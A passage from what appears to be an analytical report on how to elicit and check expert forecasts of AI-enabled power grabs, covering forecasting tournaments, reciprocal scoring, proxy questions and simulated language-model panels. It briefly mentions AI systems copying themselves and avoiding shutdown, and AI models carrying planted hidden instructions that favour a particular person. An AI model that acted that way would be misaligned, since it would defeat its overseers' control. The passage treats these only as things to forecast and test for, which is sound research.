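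The scores may also be too crude to reveal a relationship. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero, and luck on 38 questions would make any real correlation look smaller than it is. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

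More questions will be resolved in 2030, but the answers to the most important ones will give almost no help in judging which group forecasts better. The experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.35%, and the superforecasters gave it 0.01%. If no catastrophe happens, that result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

### Sceptics and worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find near-term events that would distinguish people sceptical about AI risk from people concerned about it. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study in April and May 2023 with 11 participants from each camp. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts, but they don't represent AI experts in general, because the organisers found them through the project's funder and the effective altruism community,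 where worry about AI is common.

Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

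The organisers asked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and should change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that, averaged over the possible answers, learning the answer would reduce the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 1.2 points.

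That is probably the project's most direct evidence about carry-over, although it concerns single events rather than records. The participants searched for eight weeks and, by their own estimates, found hardly any near events from which they would learn much about the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this is partly to be expected, because people would probably disagree less if a single question could settle a large disagreement. Several cruxes combined might be more informative, but the organisers don't know how closely the answers would be related.

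Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause some very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. But the median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group. A panel on power grabs before the end of 2045 could split in the same way, with half its members giving tiny probabilities mainly because they think the deadline is too early.

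A commenter on the institute's post argues that if a long argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably a bad argument. This seems reasonable for most arguments about the future, but for unprecedented events it assumes that these people's records carry over, which is the point in dispute. Another commenter suggests that the concerned group relied on long arguments because it had to. A sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will come. Anyone who predicts an AI-enabled power grab has to do the same.

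### Who foresaw the progress of AI?

The tournament's forecasters did badly on AI itself. They estimated how well AI systems would do on three standard tests and when one would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

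| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected these results to come later than they did, and the superforecasters were further off. Both were also too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

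In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. So a forecaster's score may depend less on insight than on whether the organisers happened to ask about a field that was speeding up. A different mix of AI and hydrogen questions might have changed which group looked better at forecasting.

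In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. The large gaps between the two groups in the 2022 tournament were about unprecedented events, where a forecaster's record is least helpful.

#### From capabilities to politics

People who underestimated AI's mathematical ability are not necessarily underestimating the risk of a power grab. Their mistake affects only the first link in the chain from the section on combining answers, the probability that the necessary capability will exist. If a forecaster gives that capability a 10% chance and a successful seizure a 2% chance once it exists, her overall estimate is 0.2%. Raising the first figure to 40% would increase her estimate to 0.8%, and raising it to 100% would increase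 it to only 2%.

The tournament's extinction survey showed the same thing with real forecasters. The superforecasters remained far less worried than the experts, even when both groups assumed the technology would exist.

Tests like MATH may also be a poor guide to the first link. An AI company can improve a score within months by training a better model. Before an army can depend on machines instead of soldiers, somebody has to buy, test and mass-produce the machines and change how the army works. In that respect, replacing soldiers is more like building hydrogen plants, where the forecasters overestimated progress.

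Still, the mistakes on AI may come from a habit that also affects forecasts of the other links. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the sceptics in its 2023 study as somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. A forecaster with that habit could underestimate both how soon machines will replace soldiers and how quickly a constitution could fail once they have. AI specialists may have the opposite habit, because they have seen their own field advance faster than most forecasts predicted. They may expect parliaments and armies to change as fast as software does, and their good forecasts of AI progress aren't evidence that they know how generals behave.

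### Political forecasts over 25 years

Philip Tetlock mostly asked political experts about the next few years, but in 1988 and 1997 he also collected some forecasts for five, ten and 25 years ahead. By 2022 he could score them all. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compare the accuracy of specialists with that of highly educated people from other fields.

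The questions were about things that seldom change. In both years, forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test. India, Pakistan and North Korea later did so. In 1997, forecasters also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes, of which nine happened. For 25-year forecasts, the average Brier scores were:

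| Forecasts | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always the true rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists did very well. On average, they gave a 25-year probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to the rest, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. The specialists were also wrong less often when they gave a probability above 50% (23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others).

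The specialists had no advantage on borders at five, ten or 25 years. They gave an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the other forecasters' 41%. Errors on borders also grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast.

The groups that did better on near forecasts also did better on distant ones on the same subject. That supports carry-over from five years to 25, but not from one subject to another. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear forecasters had firmer science to work with, since the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes. Forecasting a power grab would involve both kinds of problem. Predicting what AI systems will be able to do is somewhat like predicting the progress of a weapons programme, but predicting the loyalty of officers and the courage of judges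 seems much closer to predicting secession.

The study was small and hurried. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in multiples of 10%, so 65% of all the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose fairly easy questions in a calm period. Sceptics say that anyone who read the news could have ruled out Sweden. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists stay ahead if only the three countries that tested weapons count as hard cases. That reply is weak by itself, because looking only at events that happened favours whoever gave the higher probabilities. The specialists' lead is more convincing because it also holds when the hard cases include Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which never tested a weapon.

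#### The war that didn't happen

In 1997, the same people also estimated the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nobody had done so since 1945, so of the events the study asked about, this one is the closest to an unprecedented catastrophe.

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | Nuclear specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
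| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened before 2022, so the specialists have the better scores. But the chance of those 25 years passing without an attack was 89% if the specialists' 11% forecast was right, and 82% if the others' 18% was right. The lack of an attack therefore favours the specialists by less than 1.1 to one. A single attack would have favoured the other forecasters by about 1.6 to one.

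The two groups gave almost the same answers for the next 50 and 100 years. Weighting people by their records would barely have changed the long-run estimate, as in the extinction tournament.

Tetlock and colleagues also calculated how the scores would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale and say such a result must occur whenever the best forecasters have been more dismissive of a disaster than everyone else. They recommend a logarithmic score for such events because it penalizes tiny probabilities much more severely when the event happens.

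### The case for carry-over

The best argument for trusting a good record is that some habits of judgment help with almost any question. People who give a 90% chance to events that happen half the time will probably be overconfident about power grabs too. Tetlock and colleagues cite shorter-range studies in which better forecasters updated more sensibly on new evidence, weighed opposing arguments and distinguished finer degrees of uncertainty, habits that don't depend on the subject being familiar.

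Better forecasters may also be more consistent. The nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack at 5% over a decade and 40% over a century, which is what a 5% chance in each decade compounds to. The other forecasters' 13% would compound to 75%, but they said 42%. They might have expected the risk to fall, or some very high answers might have distorted their average. But Tetlock and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons, where the specialists' answers came closer to the compounding rule and were also more accurate. Someone who handles ten-year and 100-year risks consistently is less likely to make a simple mistake about a 19-year one.

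Optimists about forecasting say that giving the best forecasters no extra weight implies certainty that their skill doesn't carry over to unprecedented events. That is a fair objection to ignoring track records altogether, but it doesn't show how much weight those records deserve.

### The case against it

Forecasting skill depends partly on knowing how things work, and AI could make some of that knowledge misleading. If machines replace soldiers, the scholars who know most about how soldiers behave during a coup could make the worst forecasts. Nuclear specialists didn't have this problem, because the behavior of uranium didn't change between 1997 and 2022.

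Forecasters of unprecedented events also lack feedback. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes the field as having slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Superforecasters could learn from questions that closed within months, but nobody can practise forecasting AI-enabled power grabs that way.

A third problem, which also complicated the ranking of Bright Line Watch's experts, is that people who predict the status quo look skilful in calm years. In the 1997 study, the forecasters with the best scores on nuclear war tended to consider nuclear deterrence robust (the correlation was about 0.5). They may have understood deterrence better, or they may have been lucky. An organiser who kept only the best scorers in 2022 would have removed many of the people who thought deterrence was fragile, even though 25 years without a nuclear war would have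 been nearly as likely if deterrence was fragile as if it was robust.

### How much weight a record deserves

Records on near events seem good enough to identify people who shouldn't be on a panel, but not to choose between two competent members who disagree about an unprecedented event. In the extinction tournament, the educated public scored far below the participants, while the scores of the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

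Records should also count for more on some links in the chain than on others. An AI specialist who correctly forecast what systems could do in 2025 deserves extra weight on what they will be able to do in 2030, and perhaps a little on 2045. A coup scholar's record is more useful for judging whether a president would try to stay in power than whether he would succeed with an army of machines, because the motives for trying have not changed.

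Organisers can also estimate the probability that good records carry over, and use it to weight two estimates. Suppose a panel's equally weighted estimate is 7.3%, and giving more weight to the members with the best records would reduce it to 1%. If the organisers think there is a 30% chance that those records carry over, and would otherwise use equal weights, their combined estimate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 7.3%, or about 5.4%. If they think the chance is 70%, the combined estimate is about 2.9%.

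## How can such a probability be checked?

Checking such a probability by waiting to see what happens takes far too long. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI-enabled power grab in a certain country at 10% per decade, and another puts it at 1%. A decade without a power grab has a 90% chance of happening if the first expert is right and a 99% chance if the second is, so it favours the second expert by only 1.1 to one. A minister who initially thought the two experts equally likely to be right would, after that decade, give the second a 52% chance of being right.

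Each further quiet decade multiplies the ratio by 1.1 again. For the evidence to reach 20 to one, the number of independent quiet decades n has to satisfy 1.1ⁿ ≥ 20:

n = ln 20 / ln 1.1 = 31.4

So the ministry needs 32 decades of observations, and if it started in 2027 it would have its answer in 2347. It can't use earlier decades, because nobody had the technology then. A single power grab would favour the first expert's estimate by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

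Watching many countries at once might speed this up. If the two figures applied separately to each of the 80 democracies in the draft question above, and the countries' outcomes were independent, one decade without the event in any of them would favour the second expert by about 2,000 to one. With a tenth of those probabilities (1% and 0.1% per country), it would favour her by two to one, and reaching 20 to one would take a little more than four such decades.

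But the countries aren't independent, because they would all face the same AI systems. Suppose the first expert gives a 20% chance that AI will be able to replace soldiers within the decade, and thinks each country would then have a 50% chance of falling. The second expert agrees about the 50% but gives the technology only a 2% chance. Their probabilities for any one country are still 10% and 1%. The chance that none of the 80 countries falls is about 80% for the first expert and 98% for the second, so a decade in which none falls favours the second by only 1.2 to one, which is little more evidence than a single country would provide.

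Organisers therefore have to check other things: the panellist's answers against one another, against colleagues' answers, and against events that are easier to observe.

### Do the answers fit together?

A coherence test checks whether a panellist's answers could all be right at once. Suppose her probabilities for capability, attempt and success multiply to 1%, but she gives an overall probability of 8%. Either she has made a mistake or she is including power grabs that don't need the capability. The organisers can show her the gap and ask which number she wants to change.

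Written reasons make some errors much easier to find. When Bright Line Watch asked political scientists how likely attacks on democracy were to succeed if attempted, some may have overlooked the "if attempted" condition. They had no time to give reasons, so nobody can tell which ones did. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting system that answered the same questions, made this mistake explicitly in one of its written rationales.

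Probabilities must also not fall as the period gets longer, so a panellist who gives 4% by 2045 and 3% by 2055 has contradicted herself. Some forecasters fail even simple ordering checks. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had 1,479 people forecast ten quantities and removed 72 people for giving logically impossible answers on at least two, such as a 25th percentile above the median.

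The probability that an event will happen by a fixed deadline should usually fall as the deadline approaches. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year and the risk is constant, the chance with four months left is 7%. Bright Line Watch corrected its forecasts of threats to American democracy for this effect, after setting aside questions that depended on the election calendar. The correction removed most of the fall in the forecasts during 2026, so forecasters had mainly been allowing for the time left. The exception was the probability that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent of the president, which had really risen.

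Organisers can require that an expert's probability of a power grab in a group of countries be at least as high as her probability for any one of them. An expert who gives 5% for France and also 5% for at least one of 80 democracies, including France, meets this requirement, but her answers imply that a power grab will almost never happen in the other 79 unless France has one too. She probably hasn't thought about those other countries. Organisers shouldn't require the risk to stay constant over time, because an expert who gives 1% by 2035 and 10% by 2045 may expect AI to improve.

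Coherence tests work best if the related questions are asked weeks apart. People who see the questions side by side can use arithmetic to make their answers match without thinking harder about any of them. Even with the questions spaced out, someone can pass every test by answering 0% to everything or by correctly multiplying three badly wrong numbers.

### Predicting one another's answers

Forecasters try harder when they expect to be scored, and reciprocal scoring makes it possible to score them when the outcome will not be known in time. The organisers recruit people with strong records, divide them into two teams that have no contact, and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. If the other team is trying to forecast accurately, the best way to predict its median is to try to forecast accurately too.

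Karger and colleagues set out the reasoning in a small model. A forecaster who submits f receives

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here θ is the true answer, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of her effort e. Her best forecast f is an average of her estimates of the truth and of the others' forecasts, weighted by α and π. More effort gives her a more precise signal of θ. The model assumes that everyone's signal is centred on the truth, so her best guess about the others is also her best guess about the truth. Under this assumption, a bigger prize gives her more reason to make an effort to learn the truth.

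That assumption fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose all the forecasters have read the same persuasive report, and their signals are centred on θ + b instead of θ. Their forecasts then cluster around θ + b, and the shared error b cancels out of f − f̄. A panel whose forecasts are all ten times too high can therefore win the same prizes as a panel whose forecasts are right.

Forecasters can also agree on an answer without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once everyone expects one of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the work, and expect careful work to lead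 everyone to the same figure, they can no longer expect to win by saying zero or 100 million. On a panel about power grabs, 1% would be a tempting answer for forecasters who hadn't done any work.

#### An experiment with known answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions such as the number of COVID-19 cases, the temperature and the oil price at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the actual outcomes, another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group took part in a lottery unrelated to accuracy. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average; lower is better.

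| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against real outcomes for middle estimates, slightly worse for whole ranges, and better than no scoring for both. This is good evidence that the method gets people to make an effort. It is only weak evidence about errors the whole group shares, because the questions closed within four weeks and concerned quantities with plenty of recent data, such as temperature. A group of superforecasters is unlikely to be badly wrong on such questions.

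The method also discourages people from using what only they know. If a coup scholar has learned that a key army unit is mutinous, but doubts that the other team knows, her forecast will be closer to that team's median if she ignores the information. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each person has a 10% chance of discovering the fact, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it, but a team of six, which is more realistic for specialists in coups and AI, has a 53% chance.

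A related problem arises when the panel contains rival camps. In the extinction tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. They would have lost points for this under reciprocal scoring, even if they were right about AI.

Organisers can still use the method to compare policies. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, assuming the government introduced it immediately. This assumption separates a policy's effect from the circumstances in which a government would choose it, which ordinary conditional forecasts mix together. A ministry could likewise ask for the probability of a power grab by 2045 as things stand, and again if parliament required independent audits of all military AI from tomorrow. The difference would be an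 estimate of the audits' effect, though the panel could share an error here too.

### Calibration questions about courts and armies

Calibration questions have real answers. Organisers of a panel on power grabs can't ask about past AI-enabled coups, but they can ask about the institutions that would have to fail and the machines that would have to replace people. Here are eight possible questions for a panel that meets in January 2027. Panellists would give a 5%, 50% and 95% value for each, as in the classical model.

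| Question | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| How many of the 179 countries that V-Dem ranks will its 2027 report class as becoming more democratic? | How often weakened institutions recover |
| How many places will the country with the steepest fall lose in that ranking? | How fast checks on power can fail |
| Of the elected presidents whose last legal term ended in 2000–2025, what percentage were still in office six months later? | How often leaders try to stay, and manage it |
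| Of the coup attempts in 2000–2025 whose leaders seized a parliament or broadcaster, what percentage held the capital a week later? | Whether a successful start leads to control |
| In how many of the 80 listed democracies will police use live facial recognition in public places by the end of 2027? | How quickly security services adopt AI surveillance |
| How many NATO armies will have armed ground robots in regular service by the end of 2027? | Whether machines are replacing soldiers |
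| For the last 20 AI systems bought by a named defence ministry, what was the median number of months from contract to first use by troops? | The delay between a capability and its military use |
| What percentage of the automated systems on a named government's public register can decide a citizen's case without an official's approval? | Whether a leader could bypass officials |

Each question calls for knowledge that a panellist would also need to judge one link in the chain from capability to seizure. A question about the price of a graphics chip would be easier to settle, but a panellist could answer it without knowing how armies buy equipment. The organisers would have to compile several of the answers themselves, but this would stop panellists from looking them up.

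The questions also shouldn't all favor pessimists or all favor optimists. The United States fell from 20th to 51st place in V-Dem's ranking in the year covered by its 2026 report, according to *Zaton demokracije na Zahodu*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur. Another institute, International IDEA, found seven significant declines in American democracy between 2020 and 2025 and no corresponding advances, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump II Sends Democracy Worldwide Into a Tailspin* (2026). If all the questions were about America in those years, pessimists would score well even if they had no forecasting skill. 24ur also reports that V-Dem counted 18 countries that were becoming more democratic, including Brazil and Poland, so the first question in the table gives optimists a chance to score well too.

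None of the eight questions relates to secret loyalties. To cover this topic, organisers could pay one team to plant hidden instructions in ten AI models and another to look for them, and ask panellists to predict how many the second team will find in a month.

Eight questions are too few to rank good experts. According to the Substack post *the forecasting proficiency test*, it takes about 100 to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Ranges carry more information than yes-or-no answers, so organisers who ask for ranges need fewer questions, but still more than eight. Suppose they exclude anyone whose 90% ranges miss the truth at least three times out of eight. They would wrongly exclude only 4% of perfectly calibrated experts, but they would keep almost a third of experts whose ranges miss 40% of the time.

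Even experts who did well on a hundred test questions might not judge an unprecedented catastrophe well, because the questions would test knowledge of today's armies. The organisers could still learn whether an AI specialist expects armies to adopt new systems in months when they actually take years.

### Events that will be settled soon

Proxy questions are also about real events, but organisers use them to learn about the risk rather than the forecasters. A good one asks about an event that is much more or less likely if a power grab is coming. Suppose a panellist gives a 2% chance that her country's president will seize power by 2045. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he'll openly defy a court within two years if he is going to seize power, and a 20% chance if he isn't. If he does defy a court, her odds of a seizure should quadruple, which raises her probability from 2% to 7.5%. If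 he doesn't, her odds should fall by the same factor, which lowers her probability to 0.5%.

Her 80% and 20% are also judgments that nobody has checked. But if she states them before the event, she can't later reinterpret it to suit her argument.

#### The US Democracy Threat Index

The most developed set of political proxies covers the United States. In December 2025, Metaculus and Bright Line Watch launched the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, the tournament that later supplied the six questions for the July 2026 survey. Metaculus (2025) describes 39 questions on topics such as elections, civil liberties and the rule of law. Forecasters answer each question separately for 2025–2026 and 2027–2028, and the best forecasters share $10,000 in prizes. The Index is the average probability across all the questions.

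Some of the questions on Bright Line Watch's list concern events fairly close to an executive coup. One is whether the losing presidential candidate will refuse to concede before the electors meet. Another is whether the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket will both put the odds of a twice-elected former president's nomination above 20%. Other questions are poor proxies for a seizure of power. Metaculus forecasters give a 95% chance that at least ten people affiliated with the president will receive pardons or shorter sentences in 2027–2028, so nobody will learn much if it happens. The average still gives the pardons question the same weight as the question about refusing to concede.

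By August 2026, 11 of the 37 valid questions for 2025–2026 had resolved as "yes", four of them before the launch. The other seven included the five events that forecasters had considered most likely, which is encouraging. But a question can resolve as "no" before the period ends in late December only if the event becomes impossible, so a score calculated in August would be too favorable to anyone who gives high probabilities to everything.

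The other two results show a different kind of failure, in which forecasters gave low probabilities to events that had already happened. They gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or accept a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress on 20 January 2026, less than six months after leaving active duty, so her candidacy counted. They also gave a 13% chance that a government department would award a $100 million benefit to a firm that had spent $1 million on a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. The Department of Homeland Security had already awarded a qualifying contract to the GEO Group, which had donated $1 million to a political committee linked to Trump.

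The forecasters were wrong about what had already happened. Their two answers get Brier scores of 0.86 and 0.76, which would suggest very poor political judgment, but they had probably just missed a news story or part of the fine print. This is worrying for a question about power grabs, because plotters would try much harder than a candidate for Congress to hide what they were doing.

The questions were also hard to write. Metaculus annulled one about company mergers because its wording misstated the roles of two agencies and required information that isn't public. It also resolved a question about domestic military deployments as "yes" by mistake, then annulled and relaunched it. Careful question writers had this much trouble with ordinary events in one well-documented country, so organisers should expect more with a target question about 80 countries and 19 years.

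#### Who chooses the questions?

*The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* praises the Index for its transparency and for leaving little room for biased experts, but points out that forecasters still have to trust whoever selects the questions. Its example is a question that mentions cryptocurrency. Buying a politician's digital token has so far been a way to seek favours from Republicans, so leaving it out would miss some Republican corruption. But critics could suspect that the selectors searched harder for Republican forms of corruption than for Democratic ones, and nobody could prove them wrong.

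The same article gives a reason to doubt the figures for 2021–2024, which the organisers filled in by checking how many of the events had happened in those years. They wrote the questions in 2025 and may have preferred threats that were new then, so an apparent rise in threats since 2021 could come from the choice of questions. According to the article, this bias should fade if the questions stay the same, because the parties' habits will change and the organisers can't adjust the list to fit.

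A biased list of questions distorts the Index as a measure of danger more than it distorts the forecasters' scores. A forecaster who gives 80% to events that happen 80% of the time is calibrated, whichever party the questions reflect badly on. Organisers could have worried panellists write half of the proxy questions and sceptical panellists write the other half. Tetlock and two co-authors suggest also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' views of which questions are most informative. This would help organisers discard weak questions, but like other forms of reciprocal scoring, it would reward forecasters for sharing a mistake.

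The Index was built to track democratic erosion, so a panel on AI-enabled power grabs needs additional proxies about AI. Organisers could ask whether, by 2030, any government will confirm that an AI system in official use contained hidden instructions favouring a particular person. Experts who had dismissed secret loyalties would have to reconsider if this happened, but the absence of a confirmed case might mean either that the systems had no such instructions or that auditors missed them.

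### Panels made of language models

Human experts are expensive to bring together, and once they have read one version of a question, it can't help but influence how they answer the next. Organisers can instead give a language model several personas, such as an army officer and an AI engineer, and have each produce estimates and reasons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes human specialists as the most valid source of estimates. Because they are scarce, it presents simulated experts as a possible replacement or supplement, and recommends putting them through a structured process, as organisers do with people.

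*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes two necessary conditions for evaluating such panels when the target question has no known answer. Estimates must be accurate and calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and they must respond to relevant evidence. Agreement with human experts and good written reasoning count as supporting evidence, since humans can be wrong too.

For the first condition, they used published results of AI agents on three cybersecurity tests. They hid one agent's result, gave the rest to a panel of five personas, and asked the panel to estimate the missing figure. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, estimates correlated with true results at 0.91 to 0.98. Typical errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. These estimates came from a single round, so they are evidence about the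 language models rather than about the Delphi procedure.

In the second condition, Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the tests and the agents, and the correlation on two of the three tests fell from above 0.9 to below zero. Most of the improvement from there came from restoring the agents' names. The panels clearly responded to evidence, but mainly to the identity of AI systems that the language models already had information about. A panel on power grabs has no such familiar cases to recognise.

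#### Where simulated and human panels differ

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels estimated how much a language model would help someone to write malware, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The simulated GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by only 5 points, and the simulated Claude panel by about 13. In a study of rising sea levels, both simulated panels estimated that ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120. Their estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. In general, the simulated panels stayed close to human answers near known baselines and diverged from them further into the future, which a forecast of power grabs would have to cover.

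The third study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring and managing AI risks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the parts of one attack scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and the researchers ran a simulated panel alongside them. The simulated panel's probability estimates were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often much lower, so its estimate of total risk was lower too. The gap grew as the AI in the scenario became more capable, and at high capability levels the simulated experts were also noticeably more certain than the humans.

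When Lorenz and Fritz repeated that study, they found the opposite: the Claude panel expected larger increases in attackers and attempts than the humans did in the scenarios with more capable AI. So organisers can't correct simulated panels by always raising or always lowering their answers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their models for decisions at this stage.

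#### What rerunning a panel can reveal

Simulated panels may be most useful for testing how a question is worded. In the SaferAI study, one question was about how much victims pay in a successful ransomware attack. The background sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two, although the question was only about victims who do pay. Lorenz and Fritz found this mistake in the simulated experts' written reasoning. After they clarified the question and ran it again, most of the gap between the simulated and human answers disappeared.

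Organisers could do the same with the draft question on power grabs before any human expert sees it. They could remove the clause about AI use, change 100 plotters to 20, or include a vivid scenario in half the runs. If the estimate triples when the scenario is included, the scenario might well sway human panellists too. Organisers could also ask about each link in a fresh conversation, so that the language model has no earlier answers to match, and use the results for a coherence test.

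Agreement within a simulated panel means very little, though. Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points at first and 0.5 points after seeing one another's answers. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. If the personas' errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging a thousand of them would be about as precise as averaging 1.1 independent experts.

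Using several language models helps, but they share much of their training data. The literature on AI-enabled coups is small, so any model trained on the subject probably learned from the same few reports. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* mentions earlier work that found a bias towards well-represented contexts, so the models simulating experts may also have learned far more about Washington than about most of the 80 capitals in the draft question.

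#### AI forecasters on the Index

AI forecasting systems have begun to build a record on political events. Bright Line Watch compared the Metaculus forecasts on the Democracy Threat Index with those of three such systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. All three have finished or currently rank in the top ten of several hundred entrants in recent Metaculus tournaments.

These systems exposed the two missed events. Preseen and FutureSearch gave the question about a military leader 100% and 99%, citing Lacore's candidacy. FutureSearch gave the question about benefits for donors 92%, citing the GEO Group contract. Metaculus then resolved both questions as "yes". Mantic missed both, with forecasts of 24% and 31%.

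The same thoroughness also produced some doubtful answers. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would no longer have a law it previously had against abusive lawsuits over speech, compared with 3% on Metaculus. On this and three other questions, at least one system gave a high probability because it interpreted past events as meeting the criteria, but Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient to recommend a "yes". An organiser could use such systems to search for overlooked events and have a person check each claim.

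For 2025–2026, the correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median of the three systems was 0.30, largely because of these disputes about what had already happened. For 2027–2028, where past events can't settle the questions, it was 0.88. That figure overstates the confirmation, because part of it comes from events that had already occurred once and that everyone expected to happen again. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.65. The two sets of forecasts may also not be independent, since the systems and the human forecasters could have relied on the same news reports, and the systems could have seen the Metaculus forecasts, which are public.

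The systems also differed in the average probability they gave the 2027–2028 events, which was 42% for FutureSearch, 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen. Outcomes will eventually show which system was closest on these questions, but a forecast of a power grab by 2045 can't be checked this way.

#### Leanings in models' judgments of democracy

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, measured such leanings. They had two language models rate 171 countries on 53 of V-Dem's indicators for 2023, such as media bias, and compared the results with the ratings from V-Dem's experts. GPT-4o gave lower average ratings than the experts for about 80% of countries, and Llama-3.1 gave higher ones for 97%. Both models matched the experts almost perfectly where the experts agreed with one another, and differed most on the countries the experts found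 hardest to rate.

Averaging the two models' ratings removed most of the difference, but only because one set happened to be too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. Weidmann and colleagues warn that nobody knows beforehand which way a model's ratings will lean. Both models are now old, and newer ones may lean differently, so organisers would have to repeat the comparison for each model they use. They can check democracy ratings against V-Dem's, though V-Dem's experts may also be biased. They have no trusted human estimate against which to check a model's probability of an AI-enabled power grab.

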